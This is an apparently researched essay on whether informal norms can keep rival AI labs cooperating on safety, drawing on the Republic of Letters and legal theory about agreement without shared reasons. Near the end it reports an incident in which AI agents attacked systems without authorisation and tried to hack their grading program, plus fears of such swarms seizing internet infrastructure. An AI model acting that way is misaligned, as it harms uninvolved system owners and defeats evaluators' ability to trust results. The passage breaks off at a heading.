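# Can Shared Norms of Conduct Sustain Safety Cooperation Among Rival AI Labs?

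## What does cooperation on safety ask of rival AI labs?

In September 2026, several AI labs began to discuss common safety standards while their industry argued in public about how dangerous AI is. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, a division of Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

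On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without the government's help. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on labs to slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The four biggest labs took nine hours that Saturday to endorse a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. By 15 September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on an industry standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later six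 companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with President Trump.

Others in the industry objected. The head of Cohere, a Canadian lab, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can do so alone (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

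All these labs sell similar products to the same customers, and they compete for researchers, computing power and investors' money. Meta lured a single engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, according to Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety. Putting it into practice* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for public share offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the rest of the year while it continued its safety efforts.

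### Norms, doctrine and defection

A *safety practice* is something a lab does to reduce harm from its models, such as checking before release whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A *conduct norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a group behave, which they maintain through approval and disapproval rather than law. For example, labs would have a conduct norm if they expected whoever found a way around a common safeguard to warn the others before publishing it, and thought less of a lab that kept quiet. A practice that one lab follows for its own reasons is not a conduct norm until other labs expect it.

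A *doctrine* is a set of beliefs that a group expects its members to hold. Among AI labs, it would be a view of how dangerous AI is and why. On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all"; Huang said the same day that such an outlook "is not grounded on science". A group of labs that admitted only those who agreed with Chughtai would have a doctrine. If it instead admitted companies on either side, provided they tested their models and reported accidents, it would have conduct norms without a doctrine.

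A lab's *reputation* is what others expect of it based on its record, along with the trust and help that follow. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021, has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated*, 2026). That reputation helps the company with researchers who worry about AI, but it is at risk when one of them resigns with a public warning, as Jacob Coxon did in September.

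*Defection* is breaking a shared norm for private gain while others keep it. For example, a lab would be defecting if it agreed with its rivals to test each new model for a month, then released one after a week to win customers from those still testing. The term comes from game theory. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use it slightly more broadly, saying that an AI company defects when it lets its investment in responsible development fall below an acceptable level. They add that a company can do this unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences of investing less.

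### A ladder of cooperation

Felstead lists forms that cooperation between labs could take, including sharing information about incidents, testing one another's models, pooling computing power and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some forms would require labs to give up far more than others. The table lists five kinds of cooperation, from the least demanding to the most.

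| Rung | What a lab gives up | What its rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing a discovered flaw | Staff time, some embarrassment, the edge of having fixed the flaw first | The flaws it reports, not those it keeps quiet about |
| 2. Testing a rival's model | Staff and computing time; the lab under test also shows a competitor its weaknesses | Results for the model it handed over |
| 3. Publishing a safety framework | Little at first; freedom of action later | The text, but seldom whether the lab follows it |
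| 4. Delaying a release | Weeks or months of sales and new users | A late launch, but not the reason for it |
| 5. Slowing development | Its place in the race, and perhaps its investors' patience | Very little until a model comes out |

This order is rough. A lab may lose more by sharing a flaw that reveals how it trains its models than by accepting a week's delay. Still, labs have clearly found the steps lower in the order easier to take. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, long before anyone at either company proposed a shared limit on the pace of development.

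The middle rung is a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood early in the year. Meta's had a "high" risk level at which the company would not release a model and a "critical" level at which it would stop development. OpenAI's provided for a halt to further development at its own "critical" level until the safeguards were good enough. Writing such a commitment takes little work. The burden comes later, because keeping it means moving to one of the top two rungs, possibly when doing so is most damaging commercially and possibly without other labs doing the same.

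Meta's Muse agent is a recent example of delay. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held it back for several months to make it safe and secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If his account is accurate, a lab will sometimes delay a release without any norm at all. But the account is the company's own, and an insecure agent would have hurt Meta's customers and therefore Meta. The case provides little evidence about delays that mainly protect people other than a lab's customers.

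Slowing development does not mean stopping it. Amodei's proposal leaves training and technical progress running, at a rate that gives companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was frank about the price, writing that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.)

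The more demanding forms of cooperation also depend more on what rivals do. Reporting a flaw is about equally burdensome for a lab whatever its rivals do, but a lab that delays or slows its work loses ground unless the others do the same. The plan from Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, follows this division. Anthropic immediately committed, on its own, to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. Amodei did not offer to slow down much before other labs did. He left limits on the rate of progress for labs in democratic countries to agree on together, with government support where the law is an obstacle.

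### Why competition discourages safety work

Most obviously, safety work slows a lab down. Askell and colleagues reason that the money and staff spent on testing a system, researching its effects and making it reliable could instead have gone into building a less constrained system sooner. This matters most when being first brings an advantage. An early leader can win customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and can secure scarce researchers, data and hardware before others do. If one company reduces its safety work to speed up, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but they are all building riskier systems. Each would have preferred that nobody reduce safety work. More competitors may make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and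 the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed.

Drug companies also gain from being early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have raised minimum safety standards in older industries, and they judged these forces weaker in AI. They also concede that the advantage of moving first may be small or absent, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They analyze the more pessimistic case, in which moving first does bring an advantage. The labs' hurried releases and enormous pay offers since then suggest that they consider speed very valuable.

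In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave under such pressure by having 338 participants play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

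The researchers had expected a higher ceiling to make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The rival's previous move did, with the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly 1.8 times as high after the other player had chosen it. Players who fell behind also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The researchers ran these exploratory analyses after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were individuals facing a private loss, not companies facing a disaster that would hit both. With those reservations, the effect of the rival's previous move bears directly on norms, because restraint spread between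 players as well as recklessness. A player whose rival had just played Safe was more likely to switch to Safe.

Safety work takes time, and a lab also bears its full cost while collecting only some of the benefit. Much of the harm that AI can do falls on people who never bought the product, and it may be slow to appear or hard to trace, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the problem as an ordinary market failure. Customers also put little pressure on labs, because few can judge how safe a complex model is. Safety work can also benefit other firms, who may then do less of their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this for companies that build products on one provider's AI model. Each company aims for a certain level of safety and adds only what the provider has not already supplied, so when the provider spends more, the companies spend less. Total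 safety stays the same until the provider alone exceeds the target. Rival labs are in a somewhat different position, but a lab that could count on its competitors to find and report flaws would still have less reason to look for them. Free-riding could therefore weaken even the least demanding forms of cooperation.

Labs also have difficulty seeing what their rivals have done. Leading labs have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell, and outsiders have so far made few assessments of whether labs follow their own frameworks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a formal model to show that such concealment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a lab that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Vague promises add to the difficulty because, as Askell and colleagues point out, there may be no clear line between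 keeping an agreement and breaking it. If two labs agree to test "thoroughly", an honest lab can appear to be cheating, and a cheating lab can claim to have complied. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step because nobody outside a lab can verify its commitment to slow down.

Zuckerberg replies that competition itself makes models safer, and he is partly right. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that compete on safety invest more in it, although competition also reduces the profits that fund the investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead labs to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of ordinary accident, because doing so improves their products, but that labs neglect forward-looking research into rare catastrophes. Customers notice when an agent deletes files and take their business elsewhere,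 but they cannot tell when a lab has skipped a test for a danger that has not yet occurred. Shared norms are therefore least necessary where carelessness already loses customers, and the case for them rests on the safety work that buyers cannot see and rivals are tempted to skip.

### What "sustain" means

Could norms of conduct, maintained by the labs' own approval and disapproval, keep rival labs to safety practices that hurt them commercially while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is? To sustain cooperation, a norm has to survive a strong temptation to defect. A lab might, for example, find that its new model fails one of its own safety tests a week before a competitor's launch, while investors are watching and nobody outside the lab knows about the failure. If it delays because of what other labs expect, the norm has influenced its decision. A signature does not show that a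 norm has such influence, and neither does good behaviour that requires no sacrifice. The endorsements of 12 September were remarkable for rivals who seldom agree, but none of the four labs had to give up a customer that day.

The Republic of Letters was an informal community of European scholars linked by letters, visits, journals and favours. The historian Anne Goldgar argued that between 1680 and 1750, how its members behaved did more to hold it together than what they believed. If she is right, a group of rivals can hold together without a common doctrine, which AI labs lack and show no sign of acquiring.

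## What held the Republic of Letters together?

*The Ideal and Reality of the Republic of Letters in the Enlightenment* (Daston, 1991) describes the Republic of Letters as a realm without location, formal administration or buildings that nevertheless had power over what its members thought and did. According to the historian Dirk van Miert, in *What was the Republic of Letters*, the name first appears in a letter that the Italian scholar Francesco Barbaro wrote in 1417, and historians generally agree that the community broke up only in the last decades of the eighteenth century. Scholars on opposite sides kept writing to each other during the wars of religion that divided Europe for part of that time.

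In *Impolite Learning*, Goldgar (1995) studies how these scholars treated one another between 1680 and 1750. She relies heavily on unpublished letters and works out the community's rules from cases where someone broke them by plagiarism, theft, insult or impersonation. She argues that scholars in this period turned their attention from what they debated to how they debated. Reviewers praised her account of how the community worked, but two disputed her claim that manners mattered more to these scholars than ideas.

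### How a newcomer got in

People joined the Republic by writing letters and stayed in it by answering them. Van Miert compares it to social media, where someone without connections is not a member, however sociable they are elsewhere. Members included professors, secretaries, courtiers, physicians, lawyers and people with private means, nearly all of them men. By the time of the French Revolution there were, by one estimate, perhaps thirty thousand active correspondents, so no member can have known more than a small fraction of the others.

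A letter of 1565 that van Miert describes shows how a beginner took part in the Republic of Letters. Joseph Scaliger, later one of the most famous scholars in Europe, was then twenty-five and living in a castle in the French countryside. He wrote to a man in Paris whom he had never met, and began by saying how much he valued their friendship. He said he had corrected part of a dictionary the man had sent him, and asked for the rest. He also corrected a Greek passage quoted by the Roman poet Juvenal. Then he asked for a second dictionary, which he promised to pay for, and for a contribution to his own book on the Roman author Varro. His correspondent bought him the dictionary for eight sous. France was then in a civil war, and Scaliger had just converted from Catholicism to Calvinism.

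By Goldgar's period, the Republic was centred in Holland, and French was replacing Latin as its common language. In 1685 Louis XIV ended the legal toleration of French Protestants, the Huguenots, and many of their scholars went into exile. The historian Anthony Grafton, reviewing Goldgar's book in the London Review of Books, calls these exiles the main pillars of the late seventeenth-century Republic.

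An ambitious young man could get noticed by supplying a senior scholar with a text or an inscription, editing the letters of a dead celebrity, or translating a living author into French. Pierre Coste translated John Locke and gradually gave more space in his translations to his own notes, some of which contradicted Locke. Once a newcomer had published in the right places and been received well in the journals, he could do favours for others and claim their friendship and hospitality in return.

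Scholars also travelled long distances to meet foreign colleagues, partly because contacts abroad improved their standing at home. *The secret life of Walter Shandy* (Smith, 1995), a review of Goldgar for the Independent, describes reputation as a kind of credit that grew as a scholar's name spread. Junior scholars called on senior ones and hoped to be of use, although members liked to say they were all equal.

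### How favours became obligations

Scholars who also claimed to be gentlemen expected civility from one another. In *Civil disorder as critics arrive* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the cultural historian Peter Burke says this meant helping each other, passing on information, giving books and judging work impartially. It could be expensive. A close friend of the scholar Johann Georg Graevius said postage took up almost a fifth of Graevius's yearly income.

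Some of the largest favours concerned publication. An author in a provincial German town who wanted a Dutch publisher usually knew nothing about publishers' methods or terms. He could send his manuscript to a corrector such as Charles de la Motte or Prosper Marchand, sometimes as a stranger. The corrector looked for a printer, told the author whether to accept the proposed format, typeface and fee, and often tidied the text. The author paid him nothing for this but thanked him with praise and a copy of the book. If all went well, the printer then hired the corrector to read the proofs.

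The review journals that multiplied around 1700 depended on similar goodwill. Many outside reviewers wrote at length in return for a free copy, some publicity and friendly letters from the editor. Editors regularly promised to avoid ground that another journal already covered, allow no insults to authors, and favor no religious or political party. Grafton remarks that the journals rarely lived up to these ideals.

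Goldgar compares her scholars to the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific, whose gift exchanges anthropologists have long studied. Smith found the comparison belittling, but it helps to explain why favours could bind people more closely than purchases. A buyer's obligation ends with payment, whereas someone given a rare book owes something unspecified in return, at no fixed date, and the relationship continues in the meantime.

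This also gave members something to take away from an offender. A group imposes a *reputational sanction* when it responds to a broken norm by lowering the offender's standing and withdrawing the help and trust that come with it. A scholar with a reputation for stealing manuscripts could expect people to stop sending them. This penalty needed no court, but other scholars had to hear about the offence and care about it.

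### Living with religious and national division

Scholars dealt with their deepest disagreements mainly by not mentioning them. As van Miert explains, they tended to ignore their correspondents' different religion and politics. Often they even avoided saying that they respected a correspondent's different background, because saying so would have drawn attention to it. They did this partly out of idealism and partly out of self-interest. A Protestant who wanted a copy of a manuscript in a Catholic library had good reason to leave theology out of the letter.

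The habit allowed Protestants and Catholics to cooperate. Van Miert records in *Intellectual and Academic Networks 1450–1800* that the Protestants Hugo Grotius, Daniel Heinsius and Claude Saumaise all kept up contacts with Catholic scholars. Pierre-Daniel Huet, a Catholic bishop, had studied under Protestants and remained their friend. Nationality seems to have been less of an obstacle than religion. Daston argues that loyalties such as those dividing Protestants from Catholics had a stronger hold on people at the time than loyalty to a nation-state.

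Scholars found it harder to stay silent about religion when it was the subject of their work. When the Protestant clergyman Gilbert Burnet published a history of the Reformation, the controversies that followed with his French colleagues read, in Burke's words, "like a continuation of the wars with Louis XIV". The Huguenots also disagreed among themselves about whether their churches could demand orthodox views from Protestant writers or censor their books. This dispute was about the terms on which scholars could write at all, so they could not simply leave it out of their letters.

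### Why manners came to matter more than content

Goldgar thinks two outside pressures changed what scholars cared about, the demands of the marketplace and competition from the newer, popular Enlightenment writing. Grafton's review gives more detail. Many publishers were dropping heavily annotated scholarship for plays, novels and travel books, which sold better. Latin books lost their appeal rapidly after 1700. Fashionable society mocked scholars as pedants, and scholars were losing their social privileges. In the German state of Hessen-Kassel, a 1762 ruling gave holders of doctorates the same social rank as valets and pastry-cooks.

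Scholars had no common set of ideas to unite around in response to these pressures, and many of their disputes had proved impossible to settle. According to Goldgar, they turned instead to how a scholar ought to behave, which they could agree on. Good manners were also useful outside the community, because they supported the claim that learning, like military service, made a man noble. The same pressures made scholars more reluctant to replace their old personal ties with a more professional and academic organisation, although the journals and the correctors were already moving in that direction.

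Van Miert notes that scholars had always had some unspoken agreement about sharing information and respecting authorship, but began to discuss codes of conduct openly from the late seventeenth century. Journal contributors wrote about how scholars should behave as well as about their findings.

Part of Goldgar's evidence is how little many of these courtesies achieved. Scholars sent elaborate compliments to strangers and toured small-town libraries, filling thick diaries. A morning's visit might bring a traveller a cup of chocolate, a look at two or three rare editions and some dry talk about books. Goldgar reasons that these activities must have been important to the community, since scholars would otherwise have abandoned them. This inference is weak, because people also keep up empty customs out of habit or because nobody wants to be the first to stop. Some of the visits also had a practical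 use, since a young man who had met fifty professors could later write to them.

The causal argument also weakens the case that conduct held the Republic together. If scholars became preoccupied with manners because their community was under strain, the preoccupation was partly a symptom of that strain. The Republic had already existed for more than two centuries, and it broke up within a few decades of the end of Goldgar's period. Older and less conscious habits of exchange may have done more to sustain it than the politeness of its last generations.

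### The man who said he was Jean Le Clerc

One morning in 1707, a man in a blond wig and a hat with a rose on it stopped the Huguenot d'Origny Delaloge outside Delaloge's London house. He introduced himself as Jean Le Clerc, a theologian and philologist in Holland who had edited the works of Erasmus and ran a widely read journal, the *Bibliothèque choisie*. He said he was travelling incognito to take up a chair in Oriental languages at Cambridge and had his inaugural lecture in his pocket. Delaloge invited him to dinner. The visitor gossiped about publishers and journals, and tried to get one of Delaloge's manuscripts by promising to print it in the journal. When that failed he left, insisting on walking even though Delaloge had called him a coach.

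Over the next few days other ministers also received the visitor warmly and fed him well. He invited them in return to a fine dinner at an inn in Romford, outside London, and disappeared when the bill came. He turned out to be Frédéric-Auguste Gabillon, a former monk. He cheated a bookseller out of a large sum and made wild offers to the Queen, the Bishop of London and the envoy from Hanover.

Gabillon's scheme worked because scholars readily trusted one another. Le Clerc's famous name was enough to get a stranger dinner and conversation in several houses. The hosts had evidently read Le Clerc but never seen him, which was normal in a community that relied on letters. Grafton suggests that it may also have helped that the hosts were clergymen, who were used to extending charity.

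The same correspondence helped to limit the damage, because Delaloge and others kept the real Le Clerc informed. Le Clerc claimed in public to find it all amusing, but privately the affair pained him deeply, and he organised a propaganda campaign to protect his reputation. Both he and the impostor clearly thought a scholar's reputation was valuable.

The case is a weaker example of punishment. Grafton mentions no penalty for Gabillon, who had received several good meals and a bookseller's money, and Le Clerc had to repair the damage. Scholars could not threaten to take away Gabillon's standing among them because he had none of his own. The episode also falls short of *community enforcement*, in which members who were not harmed by a breach punish the person responsible, because at least some of those who acted had been Gabillon's targets. It does show that news of an offence could travel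 from London to Holland through private letters, and community enforcement requires such news to spread.

### An offender with powerful friends

The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher, who died in 1680, was an established member with a great deal to lose. He wrote on ancient Egypt and claimed, without good basis, to have mysterious knowledge of it. Grafton's *A Sketch Map of a Lost Continent* draws on the historian Noel Malcolm, who argues that Kircher's secrecy and unfounded claims conflicted with the Republic's principles, which called for openness and full citation of evidence. A scholar who hid his sources prevented others from checking his work, and used the knowledge they shared without sharing his own.

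Kircher suffered for his conduct, but patrons continued to support him generously. His books reportedly sold poorly, and many readers ridiculed him, though others were fascinated. His fellow scholars could lower his standing among themselves, but they did not control his funding, and the patrons who did were apparently satisfied with his work. A reputational sanction is much weaker when the offender's income comes from people who do not hear the complaint or do not share it.

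Grafton does not see Kircher as much of an exception. Less famous scholars fought their way up with equal energy, and Grafton calls them "swift, vicious little raptors".

### Objections to Goldgar's argument

The most serious criticism concerns Goldgar's sources. She read hundreds of private letters, in which scholars gossiped about rivals and complained about bad behaviour. Grafton points out in the London Review of Books that modern scholars do the same in emails and late-night telephone calls, and then go back to work. He thinks that if she had drawn as heavily on her subjects' published books, she would hardly have concluded that form mattered so much more to them than content. These scholars argued passionately about Descartes's philosophy, Spinoza's ethics and biblical criticism. Grafton adds that some of these ideas contributed to the anxiety that Goldgar attributes to social causes,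 because the new philosophy and new methods of textual criticism threatened the authority of the ancient writers to whom her scholars had devoted their lives. Smith similarly complains that the book almost overlooks that these people were thinking at all.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that scholars lost interest in content, but it does much less to weaken the idea that shared conduct let people who disagreed keep dealing with each other. If anything, it makes that idea more useful, since scholars who cared intensely about Spinoza and the Bible had more to fall out over than scholars who cared only about etiquette. But it also suggests a simpler explanation. Scholars may have cooperated because they wanted one another's books, manuscripts and observations, and been polite because that was how to get them.

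Scholars' norms could also conflict with one another. Daston argues that the duty to judge impartially encouraged scholars to distance themselves from friends and family, and later from their compatriots and contemporaries. But scholars also had a duty to return favours, so a reviewer who had received a gift of books from an author would find it difficult to be both grateful and impartial. Daston accepts that scholars seldom achieved full detachment, but insists that they genuinely tried. On her account, the Republic's ideals did influence behaviour, although the behaviour they encouraged was not always friendly.

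Historians of the Paris salons have also debated whom politeness served. Dena Goodman, in *The republic of letters*, treats the salons, the regular gatherings that wealthy women held in their homes, as central institutions of the eighteenth-century Republic. In her account, the hostesses governed the conversation and so helped writers pursue the critical project of the Enlightenment. If she is right, politeness worked partly because somebody was in charge of it, and not just because the members kept one another in order.

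Antoine Lilti rejects this picture in *The Kingdom of Politesse*. He describes salons as places where the aristocracy amused itself, and where writers were welcome if they were entertaining. Madame du Deffand's list of the hundred or so people who came to her salon in 1779 includes only three men of letters and one member of the Academy of Sciences. Writers came largely for protection and money. Madame Geoffrin gave them presents and cash, and set up annuities for her most regular guests, including the mathematician d'Alembert.

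One of Lilti's stories shows how quickly a salon could punish a mistake. A French marshal, the Maréchal de Noailles, asked the young Polish nobleman Stanislas Poniatowski what foreigners thought of French policy. Poniatowski praised several French aristocrats when he should have praised only Noailles, who walked out without a word. At his next visit Madame Geoffrin reproached Poniatowski harshly. Everyone present could understand the sanction, but the norm it upheld was flattery of the powerful. *The World of the Salons*, a review of Lilti's book in Reviews in History, summarises his broader view that Parisian nobles used ideas about sociability to justify their social position.

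Lilti's guest list is strong evidence about one salon, and he reports that the aristocrats who visited Madame du Deffand also frequented the hostesses who received more writers. It weakens Goodman's argument more than Goldgar's, because Lilti distinguishes the salons from the older world of scholarship, which had an ideal of reciprocity that the salons lacked, and most of his examples come from after 1750. His work is still a reason to be careful about treating polite behaviour as evidence of cooperation, since people can follow a code of manners scrupulously even when it does nothing for their common purpose.

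More recent scholarship has made the Republic look less polite. In a review essay, *Controversy, Competition, and Insult in the Republic of Letters*, Haugen (2016) finds the newest research "short on polite gentlemen and long on cranks, theologians, and professors". Goldgar's own book includes cranks such as Christoph Heinrich Oelven, a Prussian cavalry officer who wrote vicious satires on more eminent scholars. So much rudeness makes it unlikely that good manners alone kept the community going, but it does not show that the norms meant nothing. Van Miert observes that scholars who abused each other in print usually excused themselves by saying that they had to defend the truth, which suggests that they recognised a norm against such abuse.

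The Republic may not have been a single community. In a book described in Enfilade's *New Book* (2025), the historian Koen Scholten proposes that the learned world was a web of "imagined communities", groups whose members feel that they belong together although most never meet. Each had its own way of remembering its past, through biographical dictionaries, eulogies and funeral monuments, including those he examines in a church in Florence and another in Leiden.

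Evidence from letters also points to smaller circles. The sixteenth-century Dutch scholar Hadrianus Junius corresponded with more than a hundred people, but never with several famous contemporaries whose books he knew intimately. If the Republic was a collection of overlapping groups, its members may have enforced norms mainly within circles small enough that news spread and people would need each other again. Its total size would then be poor evidence that informal norms can govern tens of thousands of people.

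The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives competition a more favourable role. In his book A Culture of Growth, he argues that scholars competed for a good name among their peers because it could bring them a post or a pension. A prince who wanted an able mathematician at court could seldom judge mathematics himself, so he relied on the opinion of other mathematicians. On this account, scholars furthered their own ambitions by sharing what they knew, both when they published discoveries and when they answered queries about them. Kircher's career shows that this mechanism could fail, because patrons sometimes rewarded him even though many of his peers thought him ridiculous.

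### Commerce and belief inside the Republic

Commerce was involved at every level of the Republic. Publishers obtained the books for review, printed the journals and paid for the copy, and editors usually kept most or all of the fee. Printers paid correctors. Authors received cash, copies of their books or both, and some complained about the "Despotique Tyranny of Booksellers". Smith credits agents like de la Motte with helping to end the old bond between scholars and wealthy patrons, so scholars still depended on money, but from a different source.

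Bad behaviour was sometimes profitable. Printers had known since the time of Luther and Erasmus that angry pamphlets sold well, and they supported the authors who wrote them. But scholars could draw on many sources of income, so no single employer could bring down the whole community by withdrawing support. Van Miert lists states, princes, universities, churches and religious orders among their employers, and says this variety is part of why the networks were very resilient.

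Although the Republic required no particular faith of its members, they lived under churches and governments that did. Catholic universities restricted their students from attending Protestant ones. The Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books, although authors could often avoid it by printing abroad. Some writers were killed, including Michael Servetus, who was burned at the stake in the sixteenth century. The Huguenots whom Goldgar studied were in exile because their king would not tolerate their religion. Doctrine still mattered to them, as their quarrel over church censorship shows.

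Religion also helped determine which scholars were in contact. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, a celebrated Huguenot, had no Spanish scholars in his network and reached Italian ones only through a librarian in Florence. Van Miert does not attribute this to religion, but he notes that Catholic universities, especially those in Spain and Portugal, were generally less open than Protestant ones. The Republic's tolerance was therefore partly tolerance among people whom churches and governments had already allowed to come into contact.

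Members did share one important belief, that learning was valuable and that anyone who communicated it was helping all of them. When Junius wrote to an old college friend in 1552 to congratulate him on a new post, he ended by asking him to continue to help the Republic of Letters. This belief committed members to much less than a creed would, and Catholics and Calvinists could hold it equally well. But it gave them a reason to want the exchange to succeed, which good manners alone might not have done.

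Nobody can say how often members broke the norms. Smith writes that plagiarism and impersonation were "not uncommon" in Goldgar's account, and van Miert that scholars often vilified each other while accusing their opponents of vanity and arrogance. But Goldgar deliberately looked for conflicts because they reveal what people expected, and a scholar who quietly returned a borrowed manuscript left much less evidence in the archives than one who stole it. Her collection of offences is therefore good evidence that norms existed, but poor evidence of how well people kept them.

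### How much weight the case can bear

The best-supported finding is that people with deeply opposed beliefs exchanged information and help for generations without first settling their differences. This finding does not depend on Goldgar's more ambitious claims. Van Miert reaches it in a different way, and Grafton, who rejects Goldgar's larger argument, accepts her observations of how authors, editors and publishers operated. A group can evidently cooperate without a common doctrine, at least when its members agree that what they are producing together is worth having.

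It is much harder to say how far conduct norms were responsible. Scholars who behaved well also gained books, introductions and sometimes a salary by doing so, and historians cannot test what would have happened without the norms. There are few cases of a scholar obeying a norm when doing so seriously harmed his own interests. Civility required scholars to spend time, pay postage, give away books and hold their tongues. Some found even that too much, and those with generous patrons or no reputation to protect could ignore it. None of the duties that Goldgar and her reviewers describe resembles a promise to hold back a finished book for months while a rival was free to publish. AI labs can therefore learn more from this history about sharing a discovered flaw than about delaying a release.

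## Can rivals agree on practices while disagreeing about the reasons?

Catholic and Protestant scholars could leave theology out of a letter about a manuscript. AI labs have a harder task, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and any safety practice they might share would have to address that danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has studied a similar problem among judges, who often disagree about what justice requires but have to decide the same case together.

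### Agreement without a theory

People who disagree about reasons can still reach what Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. They settle what to do, and perhaps a modest reason for doing it, while leaving the deeper justification open. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. Three supporters can vote for the same law even though one believes that people have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure species will yield a medicine.

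He also describes the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines. Some people wanted the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members would not have agreed on the ranking. Others wanted it to choose the sentences that best deterred crime, but nobody had the evidence to identify them. The commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Stephen Breyer, one of its members and later a Supreme Court justice, explained that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

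In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein adds that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more particular. He distinguishes this from agreement on a broad phrase, as when legislators all accept that a regulation should provide "a margin of safety" but leave an agency to decide what that means. This postpones their dispute without settling any case. Agreement on particulars also requires less of the losing side, which loses one decision without having to renounce its beliefs.

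Sunstein cautions that agreement does not make a decision right, since average past criminal sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. His judges also differ from AI labs because a court has to reach a result that the losing party must obey, while a lab can leave a discussion if it dislikes where it is going.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. Some of the researchers they wrote about were concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms, and others with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They recommended such an agreement when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support more caution in publishing research that could be misused, one because it feared criminals and disinformation, the other because it feared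 the open development of advanced AI.

Stix and Maas also saw how such agreements could fail. If the two sides don't examine their underlying disagreement, they can't know which future question will revive it. An early agreement may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas also worried that people would agree on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" when the problem required something more specific, like a certification scheme with named safety tests. They admitted that their proposal assumes the problem is urgent, which others might dispute. Some AI company leaders do dispute it, and unlike the researchers in *Bridging the Gap*, they may lose customers by cooperating.

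### What the labs disagree about

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

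Huang, who considers fears of AI destroying humanity unscientific, rejects both the premise of this argument and the remedy. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a slowdown would hurt it, although that does not make Huang wrong. For Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. "AI needs guardrails. That is not the dispute and never has been," he wrote in a post reported by The Straits Times. Zuckerberg objects to labs acting jointly.

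These positions differ on whether people could lose control of AI, how soon, and whether labs need to act jointly. Someone could agree with Amodei about the danger and with Gomez about the cartel. A norm that required members to accept every part of one position would therefore exclude most of the industry.

### Where the safety frameworks converge

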